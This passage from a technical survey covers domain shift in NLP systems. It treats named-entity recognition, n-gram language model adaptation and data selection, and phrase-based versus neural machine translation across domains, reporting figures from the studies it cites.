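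That ability carried over less well to informal text. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) reports results separately for names that did and did not appear in the training data. On the tweets from Ritter and colleagues, three recognizers found an average of 71% of the names that had appeared in training but only 25% of the new ones, which is too few to be of much use for following the news on Twitter. Their precision was almost 100% on the familiar names and 78% on the new ones. Familiar names may also be easier for other reasons, for instance because well-known people and places tend to have unambiguous names.

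### Ageing training data

The names in the news also change over time, even within the same genre and newspaper. In *Is this NE tagger getting old?*, Mota and Grishman (2008) took eight samples of articles from a Portuguese newspaper, one from each year, and compared the scores of a recognizer trained and tested on different years. The recognizer did better when the training and test samples were more similar and shared more names. Mota and Grishman concluded that recognizers might become obsolete quickly.

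Their recognizer learned from both labelled and unlabelled text by a method called co-training. It started with names that people had labelled, known as seeds. From these it learned which spellings suggest a person, an organization or a place, and it used those spellings to label names in unlabelled text. It then learned which neighbouring words go with each type of name, and used those words to label more names. The new names provided more spellings, and the process repeated.

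If such a recognizer gets worse with age, the cause could be either the seeds or the unlabelled text. Mota and Grishman (2009) separated the two effects in *Updating a Name Tagger Using Contemporary Unlabeled Data*. They divided the newspaper's politics articles from 1991 to 1998 into half-years and took 1,150 seeds and 41,226 unlabelled examples from each. They then varied the age of the seeds, the unlabelled text or both, and always tested on separate articles from the second half of 1998.

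When both the seeds and the unlabelled text were old, the score fell as the time gap grew. The scores in the chart lie roughly between 74 and 82, so a seven-year gap lowered the score by perhaps eight points, or about one point per year. Replacing the old seeds with new ones helped slightly, but the decline remained. Replacing the old unlabelled text with new text almost eliminated the decline, even when the seeds dated from 1991.

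For example, the recognizer labelled Sendero Luminoso, the Peruvian guerrilla group, as a person when its unlabelled text was old. The test article mentioned "the messianism of the Peruvian Sendero Luminoso", which could well describe a person. The unlabelled text from late 1998 also contained "leader of Sendero Luminoso" and "actions of Sendero Luminoso", which suggest an organization. The name was not among the seeds, so the recognizer learned its type entirely from unlabelled text.

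Adding more unlabelled text did not make up for its age. When Mota and Grishman added older and older articles, the scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and in most cases a smaller amount of text from late 1998 did better. They could not explain why new seeds helped so little. This may be partly because there were about 36 unlabelled examples for every seed. The result comes from one newspaper and one learning method, and a recognizer trained only on labelled text has no unlabelled text to update.

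### Newer recognizers

More recent recognizers are neural networks that first learn from very large amounts of unlabelled text, a stage called pre-training, and then from labelled names. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) tested over 20 recognizers trained on the CoNLL-2003 news data to see how well they worked on modern data. They found no sign that pre-trained models such as RoBERTa and T5 had become less accurate, although the labelled examples were about twenty years old. Other models did get worse, and they attribute most of this decline to the time gap between the pre-training text and the test data. Mota and Grishman had found the same pattern on a much smaller scale, with the age of the unlabelled text mattering more than the age of the labels.

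Pre-trained recognizers can still do badly on a new genre. *How different is different* compares 12 datasets and reports a 63-point drop in F-score when a model fine-tuned on OntoNotes, a collection of varied text, was tested on e-mails, even though the two datasets shared labels.

Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation* that standard test sets still contain names from the training data, which models may have memorized, so the scores may overstate how well models recognize names. Mathews (2025), in a thesis, tested a pre-trained model, fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003, on sets of names grouped by origin. The model still recognized names of people well but consistently missed other types of names.

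## N-gram language models outside their training text

An n-gram language model can be trained on unlabelled text, unlike parsers, taggers and name recognizers, which all needed text that people had labelled by hand. Builders could therefore train one on tens of millions of words, but they still had to decide which text to use.

A trigram model estimates the probability of a word w after the two words u and v as

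P(w | u, v) = C(u v w) / C(u v)

where C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. Smoothing adjusts the result, but all the counts reflect the topics and style of that text. Rosenfeld (1996), in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, used about 38 million words of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the late 1980s, with sums of money and other figures spelled out as a reader would say them. "Dollars" was the twelfth most common word, ahead of "it", and more than a third of its occurrences followed "million". "Nineteen eighty" occurred 83,799 times. After those two words, a model trained on these articles presumably gives most of the probability to the last digits of recent years, such as "seven" and "eight". That estimate would be wrong for many novels, and within a few years it would be wrong for the *Journal* too.

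### Similar text or more text

Rosenfeld tested his trigram model on *Journal* articles left out of training and on Associated Press (AP) stories from the same period. He also trained smaller models. All of them used the *Journal*'s 20,000 most common words as their vocabulary.

| Training text | Test text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 38 million words of the *Journal* | *Journal* | 105 |
| 38 million words of the *Journal* | AP | 206 |
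| 5 million words of the *Journal* | *Journal* | 173 |
| 5 million words of AP | AP | 170 |

The large model's perplexity was almost twice as high on Associated Press text as on *Wall Street Journal* text. The share of words outside the vocabulary rose from 2.2% to 3.9%, and the share of three-word sequences that had occurred at least twice in training fell from 60% to 50%.

The smaller models, each trained on 5 million words, had about the same perplexity on text from their own source. AP stories were therefore no harder to predict in themselves, and nearly all of the doubling came from the mismatch. The AP model also did better on AP stories than the *Journal* model trained on more than seven times as much text.

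Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, cited the doubling as an example of brittleness, because the change of source seems trivial to a human reader. (He describes the training text as Dow Jones newswire, but the experiment used newspaper articles.) His other example was that two million words of transcribed calls made a much better model of casual telephone conversation than 140 million words of television and radio news.

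As with single-word counts, more news text makes the estimates more stable but no more accurate for telephone calls. It also supplies more of the rare sequences, which mattered because a third of the trigrams in new articles from the same newspaper had not appeared in 38 million words of training text. But Rosenfeld reports an informal estimate from IBM that trigram models would stop improving after a few billion words.

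### Caches

A model can adapt without any training text from the target domain by using the earlier part of the document it is working on. People tend to repeat words, especially names and technical terms. Kuhn (1988), in *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, proposed keeping recent words in a cache and using their frequencies as a second estimate. Kuhn and de Mori (1990), in *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*, presented the method in a journal article. In its simplest form, the combined probability is

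P(w | h) = (1 − λ) × P_ngram(w | h) + λ × P_cache(w)

where h is the preceding words and λ is the weight on the cache. Suppose λ is 0.1, the n-gram model gives a word a probability of 0.0001, and the word has occurred 3 times in the last 200. The cache probability is 3/200 = 0.015, so the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.00159, about sixteen times the original. A word with the same n-gram probability that isn't in the cache drops slightly, to 0.00009.

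Kuhn kept a separate 200-word cache for each part of speech. He expected the caches to help mainly with nouns, because he thought nouns would come in bursts and prepositions would be spread evenly. In his first results, with a cache weight of 0.2, the probability of the correct word rose by an average factor of 2.3 for nouns and 5.1 for prepositions. He suggested that cache estimates were more reliable for prepositions because there are so few of them.

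In his thesis, *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition* (1988), Kuhn reported that caches reduced perplexity from 332 to 107 on a varied collection of British texts. This figure needs caution because his baseline model used the preceding words only to predict the next part of speech, which left more room for improvement than a word trigram model would. Kuhn and de Mori also had to correct the journal article, in *Corrections to "A Cache-Based Language Model for Speech Recognition"* (1992). When Rosenfeld added caches to trigram models of the *Wall Street Journal*, perplexity fell by 28% with 1 million words of training text but only 17% with 38 million.

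### Triggers

A cache makes a word more likely only after that word has occurred, but related words also help predict it. IBM researchers asked people to guess the next word of a document. In 40% of the cases where people did better than a trigram model, the word or a related one had appeared earlier in the document.

Rosenfeld used this evidence through trigger pairs, in which the appearance of one word changes the probability of another. In the *Journal*, for example, "shares" is more likely if "stock" has already appeared in the article. He chose pairs by their average mutual information, which depends on how common the words are as well as how strongly they are linked. "Brest" is a much better clue to "Litovsk" than "stock" is to "bond", but "stock" is so much more common in the *Journal* that "stock" and "bond" can be the more useful pair. For more than two thirds of words, the best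 trigger was the word itself, which helps explain why caches work.

He combined triggers and n-grams in a maximum entropy model. Like the MENE name recognizer, the model multiplies weights, but it scores possible next words instead of labels. Fitting the weights on 38 million words took more than 200 machine-days.

Together with caches and the original trigram model, this reduced perplexity from 105 to 71 on the *Journal* and from 206 to 130 on AP. The percentage reduction was larger on AP, 37% against 32%, because the caches contributed more there. But perplexity on AP was still 1.8 times that on the *Journal*, down from almost twice. As with reranking and self-training in parsing, most of the improvement came from improving the model overall.

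Trigger pairs can be specific to a domain or period. In Rosenfeld's example, "ceasefire" might be a good trigger for "Sarajevo" in text from 1995 but for "Iraq" in text from 1991. He suggested replacing the place name with a class such as "embattled region", whose members could change, but considered finding such classes automatically an open problem.

### Topic mixtures

Another approach was to divide the training text by topic and build a model for each. Iyer and Ostendorf (1996), in *Modeling Long Distance Dependence in Language*, did this with 230 million words of business news from 1988 to 1994. The articles had no topic labels, so a program repeatedly merged the two most similar groups of articles, giving more importance to shared words that were rare elsewhere. It stopped at five groups. In a bigram version, the probability of a sentence is

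P(w₁ … w_T) = Σₖ λₖ ∏ᵢ Pₖ(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁)

where Pₖ is the model for topic k and λₖ is its weight. Because the formula multiplies the word probabilities within each topic before adding the topics together, it favours sentences whose words all suit the same topic.

Suppose two topics have equal weight, and each of two words has a probability of 0.01 in one topic and 0.0001 in the other. If both words are more likely in the same topic, their joint probability is about ½ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005. If they are more likely in different topics, it is 0.000001, fifty times lower. Averaging the topic probabilities separately for each word would make the two pairs equally likely.

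Iyer and Ostendorf used trigrams and added a general model for sentences that fit none of the topics. Perplexity fell from 210 to 175 on their final test set, and WER fell from 11.5% to 11.0%. Adding a cache for each topic reduced perplexity to 145 and WER to 10.8%.

Topic mixtures also helped on text from several domains. In *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*, Clarkson and Robinson reduced perplexity by 24% with a mixture and by 14% with a cache that gave more weight to more recent words. In *Topic-based language models using EM*, Gildea and Hofmann (1999) treated topics as hidden variables and estimated them from a corpus divided into segments. Their model had lower perplexity than earlier topic models but did not improve word error rate.

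A topic mixture can only reweight what is in its training text. If none of the five groups contains anything like a telephone call, none of the topics will be useful for modeling one.

### Interpolation with a small target-domain model

Developers often had a little text from the target domain and a lot from elsewhere. They usually combined the two by linear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of two models' probabilities, as in the cache formula but with the small target-domain model in place of the cache. They chose the weights using held-out target text. Rosenfeld found that a few hundred words per weight were enough, and that a 5% error in the weights hardly mattered. On that held-out text, the best mixture cannot do worse than either model alone, because either weight can be set to zero.

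Adding text from other domains often helped only a little. For a model trained on 2.5 million words of Switchboard telephone transcripts, Rosenfeld reports that adding 40 million words of the *Journal* or even 140 million words of broadcast news improved a system's performance by only a few percentage points. By some estimates, one million more words of conversation would have helped more than 30 million words from other domains. Gildea also gained little when he added *Journal* text to a parser's training data from the Brown corpus.

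Rosenfeld concluded that adaptation methods were too crude. An interpolation weight is normally the same in every context, so a model cannot use news text for the names of politicians and telephone transcripts for everything else.

### Why lower perplexity often left the errors in place

The table compares perplexity and WER before and after some of these changes. A cache or trigger model needs the preceding words. In most of these tests, the researchers gave it correct transcripts of earlier sentences, which a recognizer in use would not have.

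| Change to a trigram model | Test material | Perplexity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers and caches, using the recognizer's own output | *Journal* | 105 → 71 | 19.9% → 17.9% |
| Triggers and caches, using correct transcripts | *Journal* | 105 → 71 | 19.9% → 17.1% |
| Triggers and caches, using correct transcripts | AP | 206 → 130 | 22.1% → 19.8% |
| Five topics | Business news | 210 → 175 | 11.5% → 11.0% |
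| Cache, using correct transcripts | Business news | 210 → 175 | 11.5% → 11.1% |
| Five topics and caches, using correct transcripts | Business news | 210 → 145 | 11.5% → 10.8% |

Word error rate (WER) always fell by a much smaller percentage than perplexity. Rosenfeld mentions a rule of thumb that WER changes by about the square root of the change in perplexity, and his own best result came fairly close to it. By that rule, Iyer and Ostendorf's reduction in perplexity from 210 to 145 should have lowered WER from 11.5% to about 9.6%, but they got 10.8%. They used their language model only to rerank the 100 best sentences from another recognizer, so it couldn't correct an error that all 100 shared.

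Perplexity was almost twice as high on AP as on the *Journal*, but WER rose only from 19.9% to 22.1%. The comparison is rough because the speakers and sentences were different.

Perplexity does not account for how easily words can be told apart by sound. Recognition errors mostly occur where several similar-sounding words are possible, but a language model can lower its perplexity a great deal by raising the probability of correct words that the acoustic model already identifies easily. Those improvements do not prevent errors.

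Perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the words that occur in the test text, but a recognizer has to compare those words with wrong alternatives. Suppose a change to the model raises the probability of a wrong word from 0.00001 to 0.001. The other words together lose only about 0.1% of their probability, so perplexity barely changes. But the language model now scores the wrong word 100 times higher, and the recognizer may choose it.

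Caches also fill up with the recognizer's mistakes. If it transcribes "tax" as "tacks", the cache raises the probability of "tacks", and the next "tax" is more likely to come out wrong too. Perplexity tests normally use correct text as the history, so they don't measure this effect. In Rosenfeld's test on the *Journal*, the adaptive model reduced WER by 2.8 points when the history was correct transcripts of earlier sentences, and by 2.0 points when it was the recognizer's output. Mistakes in the history therefore eliminated more than a quarter of the gain.

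The topic model in *A PLSA-Based Language Model for Conversational Telephone Speech* lowered perplexity by 13% when the history was a correct transcript, but by only 6% when the history came from a recognizer. The researchers tried giving less weight to words the recognizer was less confident about.

Rosenfeld advised that a 5% reduction in perplexity is usually of no practical importance. He thought a reduction of 10% to 20% usually, but not always, led to some improvement in use, and that a 30% reduction over a good baseline was significant and rare.

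### Choosing training sentences by cross-entropy difference

Builders could train a model on only the parts of a large corpus that resembled the target domain, rather than adapt it after training. An obvious way to select them is to train a small model on target-domain text and keep the sentences with the lowest perplexity under that model. But this favours sentences that are easy to predict in any domain.

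Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, corrected for this with a second model, trained on a random sample of the large corpus. They scored each sentence s by

H_I(s) − H_N(s)

and kept those below a threshold. H_I(s) is the cross-entropy per word under the target-domain model, and H_N(s) is the cross-entropy per word under the general model. If the target-domain model gives a sentence 6 bits per word and the general model gives it 8, its score is −2. A stock phrase with 5 bits under both models scores 0. The simpler method would rank the stock phrase first, but Moore and Lewis's method prefers the other sentence.

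They justified the score with Bayes' rule. Imagine that the large corpus N contains a hidden portion N_I with the same distribution as the target-domain text I. The probability that a sentence belongs to that portion is

P(N_I | s, N) = P(s | I) × P(N_I | N) / P(s | N)

P(N_I | N) is the same for every sentence, so only the ratio P(s | I) / P(s | N) affects the ranking. The negative logarithm of that ratio, divided by the sentence length, is the difference in cross-entropy. Without the division by length, the method chose far too many very short sentences and was not significantly better than choosing at random.

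The target domain in their experiment was the proceedings of the European Parliament, with about 48 million words of training text. The large corpus was Gigaword, which contained some 3.4 billion words of news. They trained 4-gram models on different selections of the news and tested them on 2,000 sentences of the proceedings from January 2009. The table shows the best result for each method.

| Selection method | Share of the news text used | Perplexity |
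|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 135 |
| Lowest cross-entropy under the parliamentary model | 36% | 124 |
| Greatest effect on the likelihood of the parliamentary text (Klakow's method) | 21% | 111 |
| Cross-entropy difference | less than 7% | 101 |

Models trained on random selections of the news always did worse than the model trained on the whole corpus, so the improvement came from choosing the right sentences. Including the other 93% made the model worse because an n-gram model counts every sentence equally, and the unsuitable sentences outnumbered the suitable ones.

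Moore and Lewis did not test the method in a translation system or a speech recognizer, so they could not say whether the lower perplexity reduced errors. They also did not report the perplexity of a model trained only on the parliamentary text, which would have shown how much the selected news added. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) says the method nevertheless became standard, but faults it for treating the two corpora as opposite ends of a single scale. If the two corpora are very similar, almost every sentence scores close to zero and the ranking means little.

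Neural networks have since largely replaced n-gram models, so these perplexities are of historical interest.

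## Phrase-based machine translation outside its training text

A statistical translation system combined an n-gram language model with a table of translations learned from parallel text, which is the same text in two languages. Parallel text was scarce in most domains, but some parliaments publish their debates in more than one language. Developers therefore trained many systems on these debates and used the systems to translate other kinds of text.

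### How a phrase-based system translates

Most of these systems were phrase-based, where a phrase is any short run of words. Koehn and Schroeder describe a widely used one, Moses, in *Experiments in Domain Adaptation for Statistical Machine Translation* (2007). Building and running such a system takes five steps:

1. Align the words. A program compares a large number of sentence pairs and estimates which words translate which. Koehn (2007), in *Statistical Machine Translation*, uses the pair "Maria no daba una bofetada a la bruja verde" and "Mary did not slap the green witch", where "bruja" goes with "witch" and "verde" with "green".
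2. Build the phrase table. The program collects matching phrases, such as "bruja verde" and "green witch", and counts how often each translation occurs. In Koehn's table, the German "den Vorschlag" becomes "the proposal" with a probability of 0.62, "the idea" with 0.025 and "the motion" with 0.009.
3. Train a language model on text in the output language.
4. Set the weights. The score of a translation e for a sentence f is exp(Σᵢ λᵢhᵢ(e, f)). Each hᵢ is one component, such as the logarithm of the phrase or language-model probability, the number of output words, or a penalty for reordering. A tuning program picks the weights λᵢ that work best on a small set of sentences with known translations.
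5. Search for the translation with the highest score. The program divides the sentence into phrases, looks up their translations and tries different orders, dropping unpromising partial translations along the way.

If a word isn't in the table, Moses copies it into the output unchanged. This works for many names but not for ordinary words.

### BLEU and its limits

Researchers usually scored translations with BLEU, using one or more human translations as references. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

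BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts only as many times as the reference contains it. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

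*Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains* (Irvine, Morgan and colleagues, 2013) gives a French sentence whose reference translation is "mr. speaker, lobster fishers in atlantic canada are facing a disaster". A system trained on Canadian parliamentary debates produced "mr. speaker, the lobster fishers in atlantic canada are in a mess". Ignoring punctuation, 9 of the output's 12 words match the reference. The second "in" doesn't count because the reference has only one, and "mess" gets no credit for being close in meaning to "disaster". The output also matches on 6 of its 11 two-word sequences, 4 of 10 three-word sequences and 3 of 9 four-word sequences. The fourth root of the product of these four fractions is 0.483, which gives a BLEU score of 48.3.

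BLEU scores on different test sets are hard to compare. The same Canadian system scored 37.4 on parliamentary debates and 15.1 on film subtitles, which looks like a disastrous effect of domain shift. But a system that Irvine and colleagues trained only on subtitles, with even more English text, scored just 18.5 on them. By that comparison, the wrong training data cost about 3 of the 22 points. (The Canadian system already had a language model trained on subtitles, so a completely unadapted system would have lost more.)

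### From parliamentary speeches to editorials

In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, Koehn and Monz (2006) describe a competition in which 14 teams translated between English and French, German or Spanish. The training text, roughly 15 million words per language, came from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. The test set contained 2,000 Europarl sentences, which the teams expected, and 1,064 sentences from 29 newspaper-style editorials, which the organizers had added too late to announce. The editorials were also mostly about politics, so the two domains were fairly close.

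Average BLEU fell from 26.6 on the speeches to 20.4 on the editorials. Human judges, mostly participants, rated the translations from 1 to 5. Their average rating fell from 3.58 to 3.08 for adequacy, or how much of the meaning came through, and from 3.17 to 2.74 for fluency. The share of French words missing from the training text rose from 0.24% to 2.62%.

The exception was Systran, a French company that entered its commercial rule-based system without tuning it to Europarl. The table shows its rank by average adequacy and by BLEU.

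| Direction | Adequacy, speeches | Adequacy, editorials | BLEU, speeches | BLEU, editorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 4th of 7 | 1st | 25.1 (7th) | 25.3 (1st) |
| English to German | 6th of 7 | 1st | 9.8 (7th) | 10.8 (2nd) |
| German to English | 9th of 10 | 1st | 15.9 (10th) | 15.6 (8th) |
| French to English | 9th of 10 | 3rd | 21.4 (10th) | 19.4 (9th) |

Many systems were too close to separate statistically. On editorials, Systran had a clear lead in adequacy when translating from English, but several systems may have been as good when translating into English. The judges compared different systems' translations of the same sentence, so a higher rank doesn't mean Systran translated editorials better than speeches. Its BLEU scores suggest that its quality stayed roughly the same while the others got worse. From English to French, all six statistical systems lost 8 to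 9 points, while Systran gained 0.2.

BLEU also seems to have overrated the statistical systems on the speeches. For German to English, it ranked Systran below a University of Valencia system whose translations the judges considered much worse. Koehn and Monz suspected that BLEU is very sensitive to jargon and gives no credit for equally good synonyms. A system trained on parliamentary proceedings has learned their jargon, which is less useful for editorials.

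### Adapting to news commentary

Domain adaptation was the main challenge in the following year's competition. Teams had about 40 million words of Europarl and 1 million words of news commentary as training text, and had to translate more news commentary. Koehn and Schroeder tried seven ways of using this material to translate French into English.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Europarl only | 25.11 |
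| Commentary only | 25.88 |
| Both, pooled | 26.69 |
| Language model trained on commentary only | 27.46 |
| Weighted average of two language models | 27.12 |
| Two language models with separately tuned weights | 27.30 |
| Two phrase tables with separately tuned weights | 27.64 |

The small commentary corpus gave better results than Europarl, and pooling the two improved them further. But Europarl was so large that it outweighed the commentary in the pooled text, so the other methods gave the commentary more influence. A simple change, which was to train the language model on commentary and the phrase table on all the text, came within 0.2 points of the best result. The top four scores are so close that their order may be due to chance.

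Koehn and Schroeder chose the weights in the averaged language model to minimize perplexity on commentary. The resulting system scored slightly lower than the one with the commentary-only language model, another case in which lower perplexity didn't lead to better output.

A language model can only rank the translations available in the phrase table. Since changing the language model worked so well here, the table probably already contained most of the translations needed. This was less true in other domains.

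### Four kinds of error

Irvine and colleagues trained a French-to-English system on 8.1 million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament. They tested it on news commentary, medical documents (mainly instructions for using drugs), scientific abstracts and film subtitles. For each new domain, they gave the system a language model and a few thousand sentence pairs for tuning, so that the remaining errors would come mostly from the translation model.

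The system translated the medical heading "mode et voie(s) d'administration" ("method and route(s) of administration") as "fashion and voie(s) of directors", making three kinds of error. It copied "voie(s)" unchanged because the word was not in its training text. It mistranslated "mode", a known word used in a new sense, because the training text had never translated it as "method". It made a scoring error on "administration", because it had seen the right translation but scored "directors" higher.

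The fourth kind is a search error. Suppose the table had contained "route" for "voie(s)", but "route" scored poorly at first. The program might have dropped it before reaching "of administration", which would have made "route" the best choice. Such errors were rare. Raising the limit on partial translations to 200 improved BLEU by about a point in every domain, and raising it further gave no improvement. Irvine and colleagues used the limit of 200 and counted only the other three kinds of error.

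"Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains" used two methods to study the errors of a French-English system trained on parliamentary text. The first checked whether the system translated each French word with the same English word as the reference. The second built another phrase table that included parallel text from the new domain, then copied parts of it into the parliamentary system to see how much BLEU rose. Separate tests added entries for unseen words and entries for new senses of known words. To measure scoring errors, a further test kept only the entries found in both tables and replaced the old scores with the new ones.

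| | News | Medical | Science | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.4% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 55.8% |
| Unseen word | 5.7% | 9.3% | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| New sense | 11.0% | 16.2% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Scoring error | 25.8% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Rise in BLEU from adding unseen words | 0% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Rise in BLEU from adding new senses | 1% | 7% | 4% | 9% |
| Rise in BLEU from new scores | 1% | 5% | 10% | 8% |

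Scoring errors were the most common kind in every domain, including parliamentary text, where the system got 67.6% of words right. Some of these errors were harmless, because the first method counts any difference from the reference translation as an error. For example, translating "doit" as "must" counted as an error if the reference had "should".

Irvine and colleagues concluded that unseen words and new senses caused most of the loss in the three domains other than news. The evidence is convincing for medical text, where adding entries for unseen words raised BLEU by 2.3 points and adding entries for new senses raised it by 1.9, compared with 1.3 for new scores. The comparison is much closer in science, where these entries added 1.6 and 1.2 points and new scores added 2.6.

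The main remedy is parallel text from the new domain, because reweighting the old table cannot supply a translation it lacks. But when Irvine and colleagues added such text to the parliamentary text, the system correctly translated only about a quarter of the medical words it had got wrong because they were unseen. Another quarter became new-sense errors, because the added text contained the word but not the translation needed, and most of the rest were still unseen. New senses also had to compete with the old ones, and in subtitles far more of them turned into scoring errors than into correct translations.

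None of the repairs made much difference on news. Irvine and colleagues therefore considered news unrepresentative of domain adaptation, although most earlier work had used it. Some of the apparent shift came from spelling differences, since standardizing American, British and Canadian spellings more than halved the effect of unseen words.

### Mixture models and selected training text

Developers with parallel text from several sources could train a separate model on each and combine them in a mixture model, often by taking a weighted average, as with language models. Suppose a scientific phrase table gives "measurements" a probability of 0.6 as a translation of "mesures", and a parliamentary table gives it 0.02. With a weight of 0.8 on the scientific table, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.484. In *Mixture-Model Adaptation for SMT*, Foster and Kuhn (2007) set the weights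 according to how similar each source was to the text being translated, and their best methods gained about one BLEU point. In *Discriminative Instance Weighting for Domain Adaptation in Statistical Machine Translation*, Foster, Goutte and Kuhn (2010) weighted individual phrase pairs. A pair got more weight if it resembled the target domain or seemed to belong to the general language, so a useful phrase from an otherwise unsuitable corpus could still contribute to the translation.

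The alternative was to discard unsuitable text before training. Moore and Lewis had developed a method of choosing sentences to train a language model, which Axelrod, He and Gao (2011) extended to sentence pairs in *Domain Adaptation via Pseudo In-Domain Data Selection*. They calculated the cross-entropy difference for each source sentence and its translation, added the two, and kept the pairs with the lowest totals. A pair therefore ranks highly only if its two sides, taken together, look more like the target domain than like the rest of the corpus.

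The target domain was travel conversation, translated from Chinese to English, with 30,000 sentence pairs, while the general corpus had 12 million. The test scores in the table are high partly because every test sentence had seven reference translations.

| Training text | BLEU, tuning set | BLEU, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Travel conversation | 45.4 | 37.2 |
| General corpus | 42.6 | 40.5 |
| 35,000 selected pairs | 39.6 | 42.3 |
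| 150,000 selected pairs | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Travel and general, averaged phrase tables | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| Travel and general, two separate tables | 49.1 | 42.5 |
| Travel and 150,000 selected pairs, two separate tables | 49.8 | 43.2 |

A system trained on 35,000 selected sentence pairs, less than 1% of the general corpus, scored 1.8 points higher on the test set than one trained on the whole corpus. Selecting pairs by their Chinese sentences alone, with Moore and Lewis's formula, gave slightly worse results than using the whole corpus. The best system used 180,000 pairs in total.

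The tuning and test scores disagree, though. On the tuning set, the 35,000 pairs scored three points lower than the general corpus, and the 150,000 pairs only equalled it. The 1.8-point gain on the test set is less certain because that set had only 504 sentences. The selected text also wasn't much like travel conversation. A language model trained on it had a perplexity of at least 77 on the tuning set, compared with 37 for one trained on the 30,000 travel sentences.

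Irvine and colleagues tried the same selection method on their medical, scientific and subtitle texts. It reduced scoring errors by about two percentage points compared with mixing in the whole parliamentary table, but errors from unseen words and from new senses each rose by one or two points. Discarding text removes some useful translations along with misleading ones.

### Neural systems on five domains

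Neural networks had begun to replace phrase-based systems by 2016. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two on German-to-English translation. They trained separate systems of each type on five kinds of text: laws, medical documents, computer manuals and messages (IT), translations of the Koran, and film subtitles. They then tested every system on all five. Each table cell gives the phrase-based BLEU score first and the neural one second.

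| Trained on | Law | Medical | IT | Koran | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34.4 / 31.1 | 18.2 / 12.1 | 6.9 / 3.5 | 2.2 / 1.3 | 6.0 / 2.8 |
| Medical | 10.2 / 3.9 | 43.5 / 39.4 | 8.5 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 0.6 | 5.8 / 1.4 |
| IT | 3.7 / 1.9 | 5.3 / 6.5 | 39.8 / 42.1 | 1.6 / 1.8 | 4.7 / 3.9 |
| Koran | 1.8 / 0.4 | 2.1 / 0.0 | 2.3 / 0.0 | 18.8 / 15.9 | 5.5 / 1.0 |
| Subtitles | 9.9 / 7.0 | 17.8 / 9.3 | 13.6 / 9.2 | 8.4 / 9.0 | 22.1 / 25.9 |
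| All five | 32.8 / 30.5 | 42.2 / 45.1 | 44.7 / 35.3 | 17.9 / 17.9 | 20.8 / 26.4 |

Phrase-based and neural systems did about equally well on the domains they were trained on, with average BLEU scores of 31.7 and 30.9. On other domains, the phrase-based systems did better in 17 of 20 cases, but they averaged only 6.8, against 3.9 for the neural systems, so neither type would have been much use there. Koehn and Knowles had deliberately chosen domains much further apart than, for example, parliamentary speeches and news commentary. Training on all five domains at once largely solved the problem for both types.

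The phrase-based and neural systems also failed differently. The subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" means "Look around you". The phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously wrong because it still contains German. The neural system trained on IT text produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which a reader who knows no German could easily believe. The phrase-based system trained on the Koran made a less obvious error, producing "And you see".

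A likely reason for the difference is that a phrase-based system has to translate or copy every part of the sentence. The neural systems chose each word using the whole input and the words already produced, and nothing forced them to translate all of the input. If the input was unfamiliar, they could continue with text typical of their training domain. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) also found that, in unfamiliar domains, phrase-based translations were mostly adequate but not fluent, while neural ones were mostly fluent but not adequate. Several methods raised the neural systems' BLEU scores without making the translations much more adequate.

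### Domain mismatch in newer systems

These results are now historical, and most current translation research uses large neural models. *Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated the five-domain test with Llama 2, a language model from 2023, after fine-tuning a separate copy on each domain. The copy fine-tuned on law scored 62.0 on legal text, about 3 points more than a smaller neural translation system. The copy fine-tuned on the Koran scored as much as 40 points lower on legal text. Some errors were still fluent, as when the medical copy translated "Tatort" (crime scene) as "the scene of the accident". A larger version of Llama 2, fine-tuned on all five domains together, outscored the specialized copies on every domain except the Koran, where it was 0.3 points behind. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about translation today.

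*Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) lists domain mismatch among the challenges that persist despite continuing research. It adds that mismatch makes automatic evaluation less reliable, with or without a reference translation. A developer moving a system to a new domain may therefore have trouble measuring how much worse it performs there.

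## Speech recognizers facing unfamiliar speakers, accents and children

A speech recognizer gets unfamiliar input whenever a new person speaks, even if the words and microphone stay the same, while a parser or translation system gets it when the kind of text changes. People usually adjust to a new voice within moments.

Builders dealt with unfamiliar speakers mainly by training on recordings of many people. Researchers call a recognizer trained this way speaker-independent, and one trained on a single person's voice speaker-dependent. Digalakis, Rtischev and Neumeyer (1995), in *Speaker adaptation using constrained estimation of Gaussian mixtures*, describe speaker-independent recognizers whose performance was good on average but varied greatly from speaker to speaker, dropping dramatically for users who were radically different from the people in the training recordings.

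### How voices differ

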